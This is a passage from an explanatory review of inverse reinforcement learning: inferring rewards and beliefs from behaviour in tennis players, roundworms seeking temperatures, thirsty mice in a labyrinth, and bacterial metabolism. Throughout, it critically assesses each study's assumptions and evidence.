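The economists' approach can also be used to infer beliefs if the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe research by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win each game they serve. Taking that objective as given, the researchers inferred what servers believed about their chances of winning with different serves. They attribute the servers' departures from the best strategy to distorted beliefs. That conclusion could be wrong if a player was also trying to save energy or avoid injury, just as the usual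 inference about aims could be wrong if a person held a false belief.

Economists have sometimes checked their models against experiments. Rawat and Rust cite two cases in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would change its behaviour. This is a demanding test, because the model has to work under conditions it was not fitted to. But it tests the rewards and beliefs together, so errors in the two could cancel out, as they partly did for the animal with the boxes.

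### Whether simplicity can settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that choosing the simplest explanation will not resolve this ambiguity for people who make mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases.

1. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Someone who always takes the motorway may like it, or may hate it and always do the opposite of what they want.
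2. More observation cannot rule out all the wrong pairs, since two pairs can agree about what the person would do in every possible situation.
3. The obvious remedy is to prefer the pair that takes the shortest computer program to describe.
4. Some absurd pairs are almost as short as any pair that fits. One example is a person whose only desire is to do exactly what they in fact do. Another is a person who wants nothing and simply behaves this way. Each takes only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of program. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the description of the behaviour, because running its planner on its reward produces that behaviour.
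5. The true pair is probably longer, because it also contains information about which actions are mistakes.

So a preference for simplicity will not pick out the true pair and may even favour an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and cannot get these from behaviour alone.

One reply is that a program's length depends on the programming language. The true pair might be shorter in a language with short commands for typical human biases, and the "few more lines" might then matter. This is correct, but whoever designs the language has to decide what counts as a bias, so the assumption is now built into the language.

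A more practical reply is that nobody considers every possible planner. All the methods in this section assume that the agent pursues its objective fairly well given its beliefs, which excludes the person who always does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann can accept this assumption, because they object only to the claim that the data justify it. The assumption is also not enough by itself to identify the agent's objective. Both explanations of the driver who corrects 45% of the error assume perfect planning, but the priorities they imply still differ by a factor of more than five.

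Researchers can also use what people say and what they do when given instructions. This evidence is still behaviour, so interpreting it means assuming that the students in Sadeghi and colleagues' study were trying to do what they had agreed to do, and did not secretly want the opposite. But few people would dispute that cooperative students try to follow a simple instruction, and this is a much weaker assumption than that their movements are optimal. The argument is therefore a more serious problem for studies of animals and cells, which cannot be instructed in this way.

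A driving instructor, for example, needs to know whether a driver's steering comes from a preference or a false belief. If the driver's ratio is really 0.37, the driver prefers small corrections, but if it is 2.0, the driver needs to learn how the car responds.

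## How roundworms find a preferred temperature

Because biologists cannot tell a roundworm which objective to pursue, they can test the strategy they infer by removing one of the worm's nerve cells and checking whether the inferred strategy changes as expected. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) did this in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. A worm that has lived with food at a constant temperature later seeks that temperature, while one that has gone hungry there avoids it. The researchers wanted to find out how the worm reaches its preferred temperature without knowing where on a plate it lies.

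The researchers kept worms at 20°C, with or without food, then put 80 to 150 of them at a time in the middle of an agar plate without food. The temperature rose by about 0.45°C per centimetre along the plate. One plate ran from 14 to 20°C, another from 17 to 23°C and the third from 20 to 26°C, so the worms started below, at or above the temperature they had been kept at. A camera tracked them for 60 minutes. The worms kept with food gathered around 20°C on all three plates.

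Yamaguchi and colleagues described a worm's state by two numbers, the temperature T and its rate of change, dT. They left out the worm's position because the worm cannot sense it, and included dT because earlier recordings had shown that a pair of heat-sensing neurons, called AFD, respond to it.

### Paying to change course

The model comes from work by Todorov (2009) on problems that are unusually easy to solve. It starts from the passive drift, which is how the state would change if the agent did nothing to control it. Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that a worm left to drift keeps going the same way. Its dT stays the same and its temperature changes by dT, each with some random noise. The worm can make some next states more likely than the drift would, but it pays a cost equal to the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old ones. The best policy is then

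probability of next state ∝ p(next state) × exp(value of next state),

where p is the probability under the drift. This is the formula that Boularias and colleagues used for whole rallies, applied to one step at a time and with the drift as the baseline.

Suppose a drifting worm is equally likely to get warmer or cooler, and the value of getting warmer is higher by 1. Under the formula, the worm chooses warming 73% of the time. This raises the expected value by 0.23 and incurs a penalty of only 0.11. Always choosing warming would raise the expected value by 0.5 but incur a penalty of 0.69, so it would be worse than doing nothing. In the inverse problem, an analyst who knows that the drift is 50–50 and sees the worm choose warming 73% of the time infers a difference in value of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

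The reward of a state is whatever part of its value the future does not account for:

reward = value of the state − log(average of exp(value of next state) under the drift).

If the present state has a value of 0.8 and the two next states have values of 1 and 0, the logarithm is 0.62 and the reward is 0.18.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, showed that the behaviour and the drift together determine the values and rewards, up to a constant. The usual ambiguity disappears because the model fixes the penalty for every departure from the drift in advance, so only the rewards of the states remain to be inferred. Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted this method, which also avoids solving the forward problem.

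### What a wrong drift does

The answer is only as accurate as the assumed drift. In every case in the table, the worm chooses warming 73% of the time, and only the analyst's assumption about drift changes.

| Assumed chance of warming under the drift | Inferred value of warming minus cooling |
|---|---|
| 27% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 73% | 0 |
| 90% | −1.2 |

The same worm can appear to like warming, dislike it or be indifferent to it, depending on the assumed drift. Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017), in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*, proved that the reward cannot be recovered if the drift is also unknown. Their proof uses the case in the third row, where the drift equals the observed behaviour and a reward of zero everywhere explains that behaviour.

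Nobody has observed a worm's drift, because a living worm never stops controlling itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed bell-shaped noise and chose its width by how well the model predicted recordings that weren't used to fit it. This is a sensible way to choose the width, but a drift that predicts well may not match what an uncontrolled worm would do.

The inferred values also depend on the drift more than one might expect. Dvijotham and Todorov point out that once the drift is fixed, the fit depends only on how often the agent entered and left each state, not on which state followed which. In a continuous track these two counts are almost the same. The inferred values therefore come from the time worms spent in each state and from the drift, which is an assumption about how they would otherwise have moved.

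One error in the assumed drift is that it doesn't limit how fast a worm can warm or cool. Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo (2021), in *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, later simulated worms crawling at 0.2 or 0.3 millimetres per second on a similar gradient. At those speeds, a worm on Yamaguchi and colleagues' plates could not warm or cool faster than about 0.014°C per second. The fit could therefore give rapid temperature changes a low value only because worms can't crawl fast enough to experience them, just as Menner and colleagues' weights went wrong when they left out the limit on their motor.

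### What fed and starved worms did

For fed worms, the values peaked at 20°C with no change in temperature. Below 20°C, warming was worth more than cooling, and above 20°C, cooling was worth more. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this pattern directed migration. They also found a band of high values where the change in temperature was near zero, whatever the temperature. They call this isothermal migration and connect it with worms' known habit of crawling along lines of constant temperature.

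In starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it. The pattern of directed migration was missing, but the isothermal band remained. The researchers conclude that fed worms find 20°C using both the temperature and its rate of change, whereas starved worms escape from it using the temperature alone.

They compare these strategies with ways of controlling a heater. A simple thermostat switches the heater fully on or off. A proportional controller heats more when the room is further from the target, and a proportional-derivative controller also allows for how fast the room is warming. They match fed worms to the proportional-derivative controller and starved worms to the proportional one. But their method penalises differences in value between neighbouring states. This penalty cut the error by 88% on simulated data, but it would also blur a thermostat's sharp switch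 into a gradual slope. They drew the map that each rival strategy should produce but do not report fitting the rivals to the worms' tracks.

Comparing fed and starved worms directly would avoid the problem of the drift. If both groups have the same drift, it cancels when one group's probabilities are divided by the other's. For example, if fed worms choose warming 73% of the time and starved worms 27%, their preferences for warming differ by about 2 in natural log-odds, whatever the drift is. It is plausible that the groups have the same drift, because Takeishi, Yeon and colleagues (2020), in *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity*, found that fed and starved worms crawl at about the same speed. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead inferred the values for each group separately, so an error in the drift affects both maps.

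### What the checks rule out

Cross-validation supports using two state variables, T and dT. The researchers divided the fed worms' data into nine parts, fitted the model to eight and predicted the ninth. Using both variables gave better predictions than using T alone (p = 0.0002). This shows that T alone describes the data less well, but it is weaker evidence that worms use dT to decide where to go. A worm crawling towards the warm side will probably still be getting warmer a second later, so knowing dT would help to predict the next temperature even for a worm that ignored it.

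To test the two patterns, the researchers shuffled the temperature records to make 1,000 artificial data sets with the original autocorrelation (how closely each temperature resembles the ones shortly before it), then inferred values from each. Directed and isothermal migration were both stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data (p < 0.001 for each), so the patterns are not just a result of applying the method to smoothly varying temperatures. The shuffled temperatures also change about as fast as the real ones, which makes the missing speed limit somewhat less likely to explain the patterns.

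This test rejects the hypothesis that the worm moves at random. A worm that worked like a thermostat, or one that simply turned more often when conditions got worse, would also differ from the shuffled data. The isothermal band could also reflect worms that had stopped, because dT is zero for them as well as for worms following a line of constant temperature. Shuffling would break up the pauses, so they could have contributed to the significant result.

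Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered around 20°C whether they started at 15, 20 or 25°C. The values are therefore enough to reproduce the behaviour they were inferred from, though many other strategies would also bring worms to 20°C.

### Removing neurons

Yamaguchi and colleagues then repeated the analysis on three strains of worm, each genetically altered to kill one type of sensory neuron. Worms without ASI neurons behaved normally and gave much the same values as ordinary fed worms, which served as a check that the patterns would recur in a different strain. Removing AWC neurons also made little difference. Worms without AFD neurons moved towards the cold. Their values rose steadily as the temperature fell and no longer depended on dT, so directed migration had disappeared.

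The best evidence in the study is that the dependence on dT vanished in the one strain without AFD. The researchers gave the method dT for every strain, and nothing in the calculation forced this result. AWC neurons also respond to changes in temperature, so losing just any temperature-sensing neuron is not enough to remove the dependence. *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli*, a 2019 review, reports that removing AFD also stops worms from following lines of constant temperature, which fits the inferred values.

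The result was partly predictable. Luo, Cook and colleagues (2014) recount in *Bidirectional thermotaxis in Caenorhabditis elegans is mediated by distinct sensorimotor strategies* that worms sought the cold or had no preference after earlier experimenters destroyed AFD with a laser. In their own experiments, worms needed AFD, but not AWC, to move towards either warmth or cold. The inferred values had to change once the worms' behaviour did, so only how they changed tests the inferred strategy.

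Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment also reveals little about AWC's role in hungry worms, because they removed the neuron only from fed ones. Takeishi and colleagues found that three hours without food barely changed AFD's responses to temperature but made AWC's stronger. When they silenced AWC during the test, starved worms placed above 20°C moved towards cooler temperatures again, as fed worms do. AWC therefore overrides the signal from AFD in starved worms.

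So directed migration can vanish because AFD is missing, or because AWC is interfering while AFD works. The inferred values lose the same pattern in both cases. The behaviour also differed between the two studies. Takeishi and colleagues' starved worms mostly lost their preference and did not avoid the temperature they knew. This may be because the two studies used different gradients.

### The turns that the model misses

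A worm alternates between runs, in which its path curves gently, and sharp turns. Runs supply far more data points than turns, and Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that their method captured only the gentle curves. They found no relation between the inferred values and the rate of sharp turns.

Leaving out turns could be a serious omission. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, worms did not veer towards the preferred temperature during runs. Worms heading for the cold made longer runs towards it and used turns to point themselves that way, while worms heading for warmth relied on the direction of their turns. Yamaguchi and colleagues' worms may have veered more during runs, because Luo and colleagues used a gradient less than half as steep and raised their worms at 15 or 25°C. But if Yamaguchi and colleagues' worms also relied mainly on turns, the inferred values describe the result of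 their strategy without including its main component.

Ikeda, who worked on both studies, later looked with colleagues for a mechanism behind the gentle curves. They built a model of the worm's circuit and searched for connection strengths that reproduced worms' recorded movement towards warmth. They found eight suitable sets, and in all of them steady warming made the path straighter and steady cooling made it more crooked. The researchers then kept this rule but made each curve go towards the warm or cold side at random. The simulated worms still migrated towards warmth, and on average they appeared to steer towards it.

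An analyst could easily mistake such a rule for a preference. Suppose a worm never chooses its direction. It keeps heading toward warmth for 20 seconds on average, because its path is straight, but toward cold for only 10, so it spends two thirds of its time getting warmer. An analyst who assumes a 50–50 drift would infer that warming is worth 0.7 more than cooling.

Worms also seem to have more memory than the two state variables, T and dT, can represent. Chen, Pillow and Leifer (2025), in *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis*, studied worms moving through gradients of salt and odour. A model with two internal states predicted their movement much better than a model with none, and a third state added little. The worm mostly steers in one state, which lasts about 8 seconds, and mostly turns in the other, which lasts about 5. Worsening conditions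 make the worm start turning, and improving conditions make it stop. If temperature works in the same way, two worms with equal T and dT may behave quite differently, and a model that assigns them the same value will not describe either one.

Researchers disagree about how much an individual turn contributes to steering. Chen and colleagues found that worms left the turning state facing up the gradient 62% of the time, compared with 53% after a single turn. They conclude that worms mainly keep turning until they happen to face the right way. Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans* that single turns in odour gradients also correct errors, and that these turns are larger when the worm is further off course. On either account, a method that misses sharp turns loses information about where the worm is going.

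### Whether the worm has a reward

Yamaguchi and colleagues write that they identified "which states are pleasant and unpleasant" for the worm. The values alone cannot support this claim, since a state can have a high value just because it leads to a better one. A worm that wanted only to be at 20°C would still value warming at 18°C, because warming would bring it closer to its goal. A very simple objective would therefore produce the directed migration seen in fed worms, and dT need not be rewarding in itself.

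The starved worms are harder to explain in this way. Suppose the value is 0 at 20°C, 0.5 at 19°C and 1 at 18°C, and does not depend on dT. Ignore noise and let the temperature change by a whole degree at each step. If a worm at 19°C is cooling, its next state is worth 1, so its present value of 0.5 requires a reward of −0.5. If it is warming, its next state is worth 0, so the reward must be +0.5. The model then implies that the worm finds it rewarding to approach the temperature it avoids. More likely, starved worms do not move in the best way for any simple objective, or the assumed drift is wrong for them. The values would still summarise their movement, but the reward calculated from those values would not be a believable preference.

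A real objective should also predict what worms do somewhere new. Yamaguchi and colleagues could have tested this by inferring the values from two of the three plates and predicting the tracks on the third, but they do not report such a test. A steeper gradient would be a harder test, because the same crawling would change the worm's temperature faster. If the values describe what the worm seeks, the analyst should be able to change the drift, keep the reward and calculate the new behaviour.

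Chen and colleagues gave a simulated worm the objective of reaching the source of a chemical. It could steer and turn only as real worms do, and it learned only when to switch between the two. Like real worms, it learned to turn in bouts and to finish them facing the right way. This is good evidence that the switching helps a worm climb a gradient, because the researchers chose the objective without inferring it from real worms' tracks. The switching could help in this way even if nothing in the worm's 302 neurons represents a reward.

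## How a mouse's goals change over hours

Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted one set of values to each group of worms for the whole hour of recording. That would not work for a thirsty mouse, which may run to a water port, drink, wander and go home within a few minutes. Several research groups have tried to infer such changing goals, mostly from the same mouse recordings.

### A night in the labyrinth

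Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the recordings for *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. They connected each mouse's cage to a dark maze and filmed the animal for seven hours. The maze starts as a single corridor that splits in two, and each branch splits again through six levels, which makes 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end has a port that releases a drop of water when the mouse pokes it, then gives nothing for 90 seconds. Ten mice were mildly thirsty and could drink only there. Another ten had water in their cage and got none in the maze.

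All the thirsty mice found the port within about half an hour, and they learned the way after roughly ten drops. Late in the night, about 75% of their runs from the entrance to the port had no wrong turns. But they also kept exploring other parts of the maze, as did the mice that were not thirsty.

A single fixed reward cannot describe a mouse whose goals change. Suppose a mouse passes the same junction ten times on its way to the water and ten times on its way home. A model with one reward for each place gives the same probabilities every time the mouse reaches that junction. Its best fit is therefore 50% for each direction, which makes the mouse look undecided even though it knew where it was going every time.

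Researchers measure this kind of failure with the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each of the animal's actions. Scores closer to 0 are better. At this junction, the model with a fixed reward scores log 0.5, or −0.69. A model that included the mouse's current goal and gave 90% probability to the turn the mouse took would score −0.11. Researchers compute the score on recordings they did not use to fit the model.

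The models use a reward that changes over time because a record of the mouse's position does not show how thirsty it is. If the state included thirst, a fixed reward could work, since the rule that water is worth more to a thirsty mouse never changes.

### Rewards that change smoothly

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, built the reward from a few maps of the maze:

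reward of a place at time t = weight₁(t) × map₁(place) + weight₂(t) × map₂(place) + …

Each map has one number for each of the 127 places, and the weights change gradually, similar to how Westermann and colleagues' weights changed during a jump. For a 20-second trip, two maps and their weights need 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every place and second would need 2,540. The fitting procedure alternately improves the maps and the weights, holding one fixed while it improves the other.

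In the model, the weights follow the same course on every trip, so the trips have to be similar. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trips by thirsty mice, fitted the model to 160 and tested it on the rest. Two reward maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and the other at home. Water was worth more at first, but home became worth more after about six seconds. The model predicted the held-out trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

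Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change to the mouse becoming satisfied and tired, but six seconds seems too short for that. A practised mouse can reach the port in as little as two seconds, so a simpler explanation is that after six seconds it had already drunk its drop or found the port empty.

For the mice that were not thirsty, the method found a home map and one the researchers call "explore". The explore map has a very low reward at home and its highest reward at a place close to home. It explains why the mouse leaves the cage, but is less informative about what the mouse is looking for in the maze.

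### Rewards that switch

A mouse may instead pursue one goal at a time and switch abruptly between them. Zhu, de La Crompe and colleagues (2024) modelled this with hidden modes, each with its own reward. The observer has to infer which mode the mouse is in. In their model, the chance of switching depends only on the current mode. If a mouse has a 10% chance of leaving the water mode at each step, it stays in that mode for ten steps on average, whether or not it has reached the water.

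Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, present a method called SWIRL that removes this restriction. The chance of switching also depends on where the mouse is, so the mouse can be likely to leave the water mode at the port and unlikely to leave it elsewhere. A method from 2015 already allowed this. SWIRL adds a reward that depends on where the mouse has just been, so arriving at the port can be rewarding even though staying there is not.

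The modes and the rewards each depend on the other, so SWIRL estimates them in a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the reward for each mode and at the chances of switching.
2. Solve the forward problem for each mode, which gives the probability of every action in that mode.
3. Use these probabilities and the whole track, including what the mouse did later, to work out how likely the mouse was to be in each mode at each step.
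4. Adjust each mode's reward to make the recorded actions more likely, counting each action in proportion to the probability that the mouse was in that mode. Adjust the chances of switching in the same way.
5. Return to step 2, and repeat until the estimates settle or the loop reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose the track so far suggests a 30% chance that the mouse is in the water mode, 50% for home and 20% for explore. The mouse then turns towards the port. The probability of this turn is 0.9 in the water mode, 0.1 in home and 0.4 in explore. Multiplying each mode's chance by its probability of the turn gives 0.27, 0.05 and 0.08, and dividing by their sum gives updated chances of 67.5%, 12.5% and 20%. When the algorithm refits the water reward, it counts this turn as 0.675 of an action. Later steps can change these figures, for instance if the mouse soon turns back.

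In step 2, the model mouse plans as if it will stay in its current mode forever, so it never plans to visit the port and then go home, although real mice may well plan that far ahead.

### What SWIRL found in the labyrinth

Ke and colleagues cut the thirsty mice's tracks into 238 stretches of 500 steps, without selecting similar trips, and held out 20% of them. They report three modes:

- In the water mode, reaching the port has a high reward wherever the mouse came from.
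- In the home mode, the reward is highest at the entrance.
- In the explore mode, the reward covers much of the maze apart from the entrance. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the port scores 1.0 and staying there 0.4, which makes sense when the port is empty for 90 seconds.

Stretches in the water mode consistently ended near a visit to the port, and stretches in the home mode usually ended at or near the entrance. This is good evidence that the modes are real, because Ke and colleagues did not give the method the locations of the port and the entrance. The explore mode is less distinct. Arriving at the port scores 0.7 in this mode, so it probably includes some trips for water.

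Both additions improved the held-out score. Letting the reward depend on three or four recent places improved it further but barely changed the modes. The number of modes is partly a subjective choice. Ke and colleagues tried two to five, and the score levelled off only after four, but they kept three because adding a fourth split exploration into two similar maps.

Their assumption that the mice knew the maze is more worrying. The 238 stretches contain 119,000 steps, or about 1,700 an hour for each mouse, so they seem to cover most of the night, including when the mice were still learning. If a thirsty mouse does not know where the water is, it has to search. SWIRL can represent that search only as a liking for other places, which is the same confusion of beliefs with aims that arose for drivers and simulated animals.

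A map of rewards also represents curiosity poorly, because a place should become less interesting once the mouse has seen it. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) instead models exploration in this maze as a search for information that alternates with trips for water. Modelling in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view, as it suggests that mice in a similar maze do much of their learning before they find any reward.

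### Longer memories and smoother mixtures

Thirst builds up over more steps than SWIRL can take into account. A window of two recent places already allows 16,129 combinations of the 127 locations, and each further place multiplies that number by 127. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed window with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything the mouse has done so far. The network uses this summary to estimate the current mode, and the method then fits a reward to each mode much as SWIRL does.

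On the same 238 stretches, the new model with three modes scored −0.65 and SWIRL scored −0.73. This means they assigned the mouse's actual moves a typical probability of 52% and 48%, respectively. The modes were again water, home and explore.

The comparison may be unfair, however, because the network that estimates the mode at each step receives the mouse's current action as well as its position, and that action is what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose the water and home modes are equally likely, and each assigns 90% probability to a different one of two turns. A model that doesn't see which turn the mouse takes assigns it 50%, while a model that does can pick the matching mode and assign it 90%. Sheng and colleagues limit this advantage by penalising rapid changes of mode, but it could still account for a difference of 0.08.

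They also report how the held-out score changes with the number of modes:

| Modes | Held-out score | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.760 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.646 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.587 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.546 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.521 | 59% |

Going from one mode to three helps a great deal. Adding more modes helps less, but the gains do not stop at any particular number. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the task has two obvious goals, with exploration as a third, and because SWIRL's main results use three. Neither study shows that a mouse has exactly three goals.

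It is also unclear whether mice switch abruptly between goals. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour is better described as a changing mixture of reusable patterns, such as grooming while turning. In the labyrinth, though, most of the patterns they found each belonged mainly to a single goal. This fits switching, but they had sorted the tracks into water, home and exploration before looking for patterns.

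### Two mice at once

A mouse's goals may also depend on other mice. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers a separate reward for each animal in a pair. A mouse must choose its move without knowing what its partner will do, so the method values each move by averaging over the partner's likely actions. It assumes that each mouse's expectations match its partner's actual behaviour, much as economists assume rational expectations.

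In simulated games with continuous movement, where the researchers knew the true rewards, the correlation between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, depending on the game and the player. Zhang and colleagues then studied five pairs of real mice that had to go to the same zone to earn a reward. In each pair, one mouse had come to lead and the other to follow. The leader's inferred reward depended mostly on its own position, while the follower's rose sharply when the two were close together. At a short distance, followers valued closeness more than leaders did (p = .026).

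The result is believable but not very surprising, because a mouse that did not stay close would hardly count as a follower. It also does not show that followers enjoy company. The pair earned a reward only if both mice reached the same zone, so a follower might stay close only because its partner was heading for the reward. Zhang and colleagues allowed the inferred reward to depend only on the two positions and the distance between them, and they claim that it is compatible with the behaviour, not that it is the only correct one.

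### Mice in an empty arena

In the labyrinth, the port and the home cage give an independent check on the inferred goals. Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL to mice in an empty arena, where no such check exists. The data come from *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023), in which Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues used software to divide the mice's movements into "syllables", short actions such as rearing or grooming that typically last less than half a second.

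Ke and colleagues took 159 sequences of 300 syllables, kept only the nine most common syllables and merged immediate repeats. In their model, the state is the current syllable and the action is the choice of the next one. They chose five modes because the held-out score levelled off at five. Three modes were more common early in a sequence, while the other two, which reward pausing, became more common later. This fits the earlier finding that mice slow down over time.

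This time, letting the reward depend on the previous syllable made the predictions worse. Ke and colleagues think this happened because merging repeated syllables removed timing information the model needed. They also suggest comparing models with and without this dependence to test whether an animal's behaviour depends on its history. That is reasonable, but the result here may be due more to how they prepared the data than to how the mice behave.

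### What the reward adds

An older model, the autoregressive hidden Markov model, also divides behaviour into hidden modes but has no rewards. For these data, each mode is a table of how likely each syllable is to follow any other. Ke and colleagues point out that SWIRL without its history terms describes the same kind of sequence when each action determines the next state.

This is because, in the formula from the start of the report, any choice of values for the states gives a reward that fits. If all the values are zero, the reward is just the logarithm of the action's probability, so any table of syllables can be turned into a reward function. Rawat and Rust warned about this reward, which only restates the behaviour.

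SWIRL nevertheless predicted held-out sequences better than the older model, and Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps. But if both models can produce the same probabilities, the advantage must come from how the researchers fitted them. Fitting also seems to explain why the model with a single reward scored −2.206, slightly worse than giving all nine syllables an equal chance (−2.197), since a reward for each pair of syllables could have matched the observed frequencies. SWIRL's better predictions therefore do not show that mice pursue rewards.

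In the labyrinth, a map of rewards rules out very little, even though its one number for each place has to fit the turns at many junctions. Suppose a mouse at one junction goes left 60% of the time, right 30% and back 10%. Ignoring discounting, the place on the left must then have a value 0.7 higher than the place on the right and 1.8 higher than the place behind. The turns at every other junction fix the differences between its neighbours in the same way. Because the maze has no loops, these differences never conflict, so if the mouse moves at every step, some map of rewards will fit any set of turning probabilities. In a maze with loops, two junctions could lead to the same pair of places, and the turns at each might require a different difference in value between them.

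Rosenberg and colleagues found that simple local rules about turning largely explain how mice explore. These rules need no reward, and they may be the better explanation of the explore mode.

Ashwood, Ke and Sheng's groups tested their labyrinth models only on other recordings from the same maze. As with the worms, a more convincing test would change the surroundings, because a reward for reaching the port, unlike a table of turning probabilities, predicts routes through a new maze. Zheng and colleagues' labyrinth can be rearranged, and their mice quickly solved new problems similar to the old one. Researchers could infer rewards in one layout and use them to predict the mice's routes in the next.

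### Comparing the reward with dopamine

Brain measurements are another possible source of evidence. While the mice explored the arena, Markowitz and colleagues measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards, in a part of the brain that helps sequence actions. Ke and colleagues compared average dopamine with SWIRL's reward for each pair of syllables. The correlations in the five modes were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27, so one of the reward maps was almost uncorrelated with dopamine.

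In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026, first released in 2025), Wu, Zhao and Wu inferred a probability distribution of rewards for each pair of syllables, because dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same transition. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, the highest of the methods they compared. The inferred distributions also resembled the spread of the dopamine measurements, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose a skewed distribution knowing that dopamine signals tend to be skewed.

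A correlation of 0.3 means that the inferred rewards account for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. This share is modest, but it is independent evidence for the inferred rewards, because the method inferred them from behaviour alone. The order in which a mouse does things evidently carries some information about its dopamine.

A correlation between inferred reward and dopamine would not show that the mouse is pursuing that reward. Markowitz and colleagues found that mice used a syllable more when it came with more dopamine. Inferred rewards tend to be higher for common behaviour, so they might correlate with dopamine for that reason alone. The first check is whether they match dopamine better than a simple count of how often each syllable follows another.

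The correlation is also hard to interpret because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Adding potentials to a reward leaves the behaviour unchanged but can raise or lower the reward's correlation with dopamine. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not recover a unique true reward.

Dopamine may not even be the right thing to compare with a reward. In tasks with explicit rewards, it carries information about prediction errors, or how much better things turn out than the animal expected:

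prediction error = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(present state).

By the noisy optimality formula at the start of the report, this is exactly the logarithm of the action's probability. Every reward that fits the behaviour therefore implies the same prediction errors, which an analyst could calculate by counting actions. If dopamine in the arena works in this way, even a perfect match between dopamine and these errors would not favour one reward over another.

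Markowitz and colleagues have stronger evidence that dopamine matters, because they manipulated it. When they used light to trigger its release during a syllable they had chosen, mice used that syllable more over the following minutes. Dopamine can therefore reinforce an action, but a mouse can learn to repeat an action without having it as a goal, just as de Rugy and colleagues' participants kept using a muscle that no longer helped them.

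## What a cell's metabolism is organised to achieve

Biologists also use inverse methods to describe what a cell's chemistry is organised to achieve, even though a cell doesn't want anything. A bacterium can burn sugar for energy, build new cell material from it, store it or release it partly used. The behaviour to explain is the rates of its chemical reactions, which biologists call fluxes.

### Balancing the reactions

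The forward problem for a cell is flux balance analysis, which Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues (2013), in *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism*, describe as the most broadly applied framework for modelling metabolism. Let v be the list of fluxes, and S a table of how much of each substance every reaction makes or uses up. Inside the cell, each substance has to form as fast as other reactions consume it, so

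Sv = 0.

Each flux also has a lower and an upper limit. Some reactions run in only one direction, for example, and the supply of nutrients limits how fast the cell can take them in. Many sets of fluxes usually meet these conditions, because a cell has more reactions than substances. The analyst assumes that the cell's fluxes are the ones that maximise

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …,

where each weight c sets how much a flux counts. Most studies put all the weight on growth, which they represent as an artificial reaction that turns amino acids, fats and other building blocks into new cell material in fixed proportions. In the inverse problem, the analyst has measured fluxes and looks for weights that make them optimal.

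Suppose a cell takes in ten units of nutrient an hour and splits them between growth and an energy reserve. The best split gives all ten units to whichever has the larger weight in the cell's objective. A measured split of 6 to 4 is therefore optimal only if the weights are equal. But with equal weights every split is optimal, so they don't predict the 6 to 4 split.

Now suppose the cell's protein-making machinery can use at most 6 units for growth. The 6 to 4 split is then optimal whenever growth counts at least as much as reserve, including when the cell maximises growth alone. An analyst who doesn't know about the cap would conclude that growth and reserve matter equally. Missing a constraint therefore changes the inferred goal, as it did for Menner and colleagues' motor.

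### From one set of weights to all of them

*Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* (Burgard and Maranas, 2003) introduced an early inverse method called ObjFind. It looks for non-negative objective weights, adding up to 1, whose optimal fluxes best match the measured ones. This is the same two-level problem as in the nested searches for movement, but Maranas, Moore and colleagues describe a way to avoid the inner search in *Systems Engineering Challenges and Opportunities in Computational Biology*. Every linear maximisation problem has a partner minimisation problem, called its dual, with the same best value. Requiring the two values to be equal ensures that the fluxes are optimal. The combined problem can still have many solutions that are only locally best, so the researchers started the search from many points.

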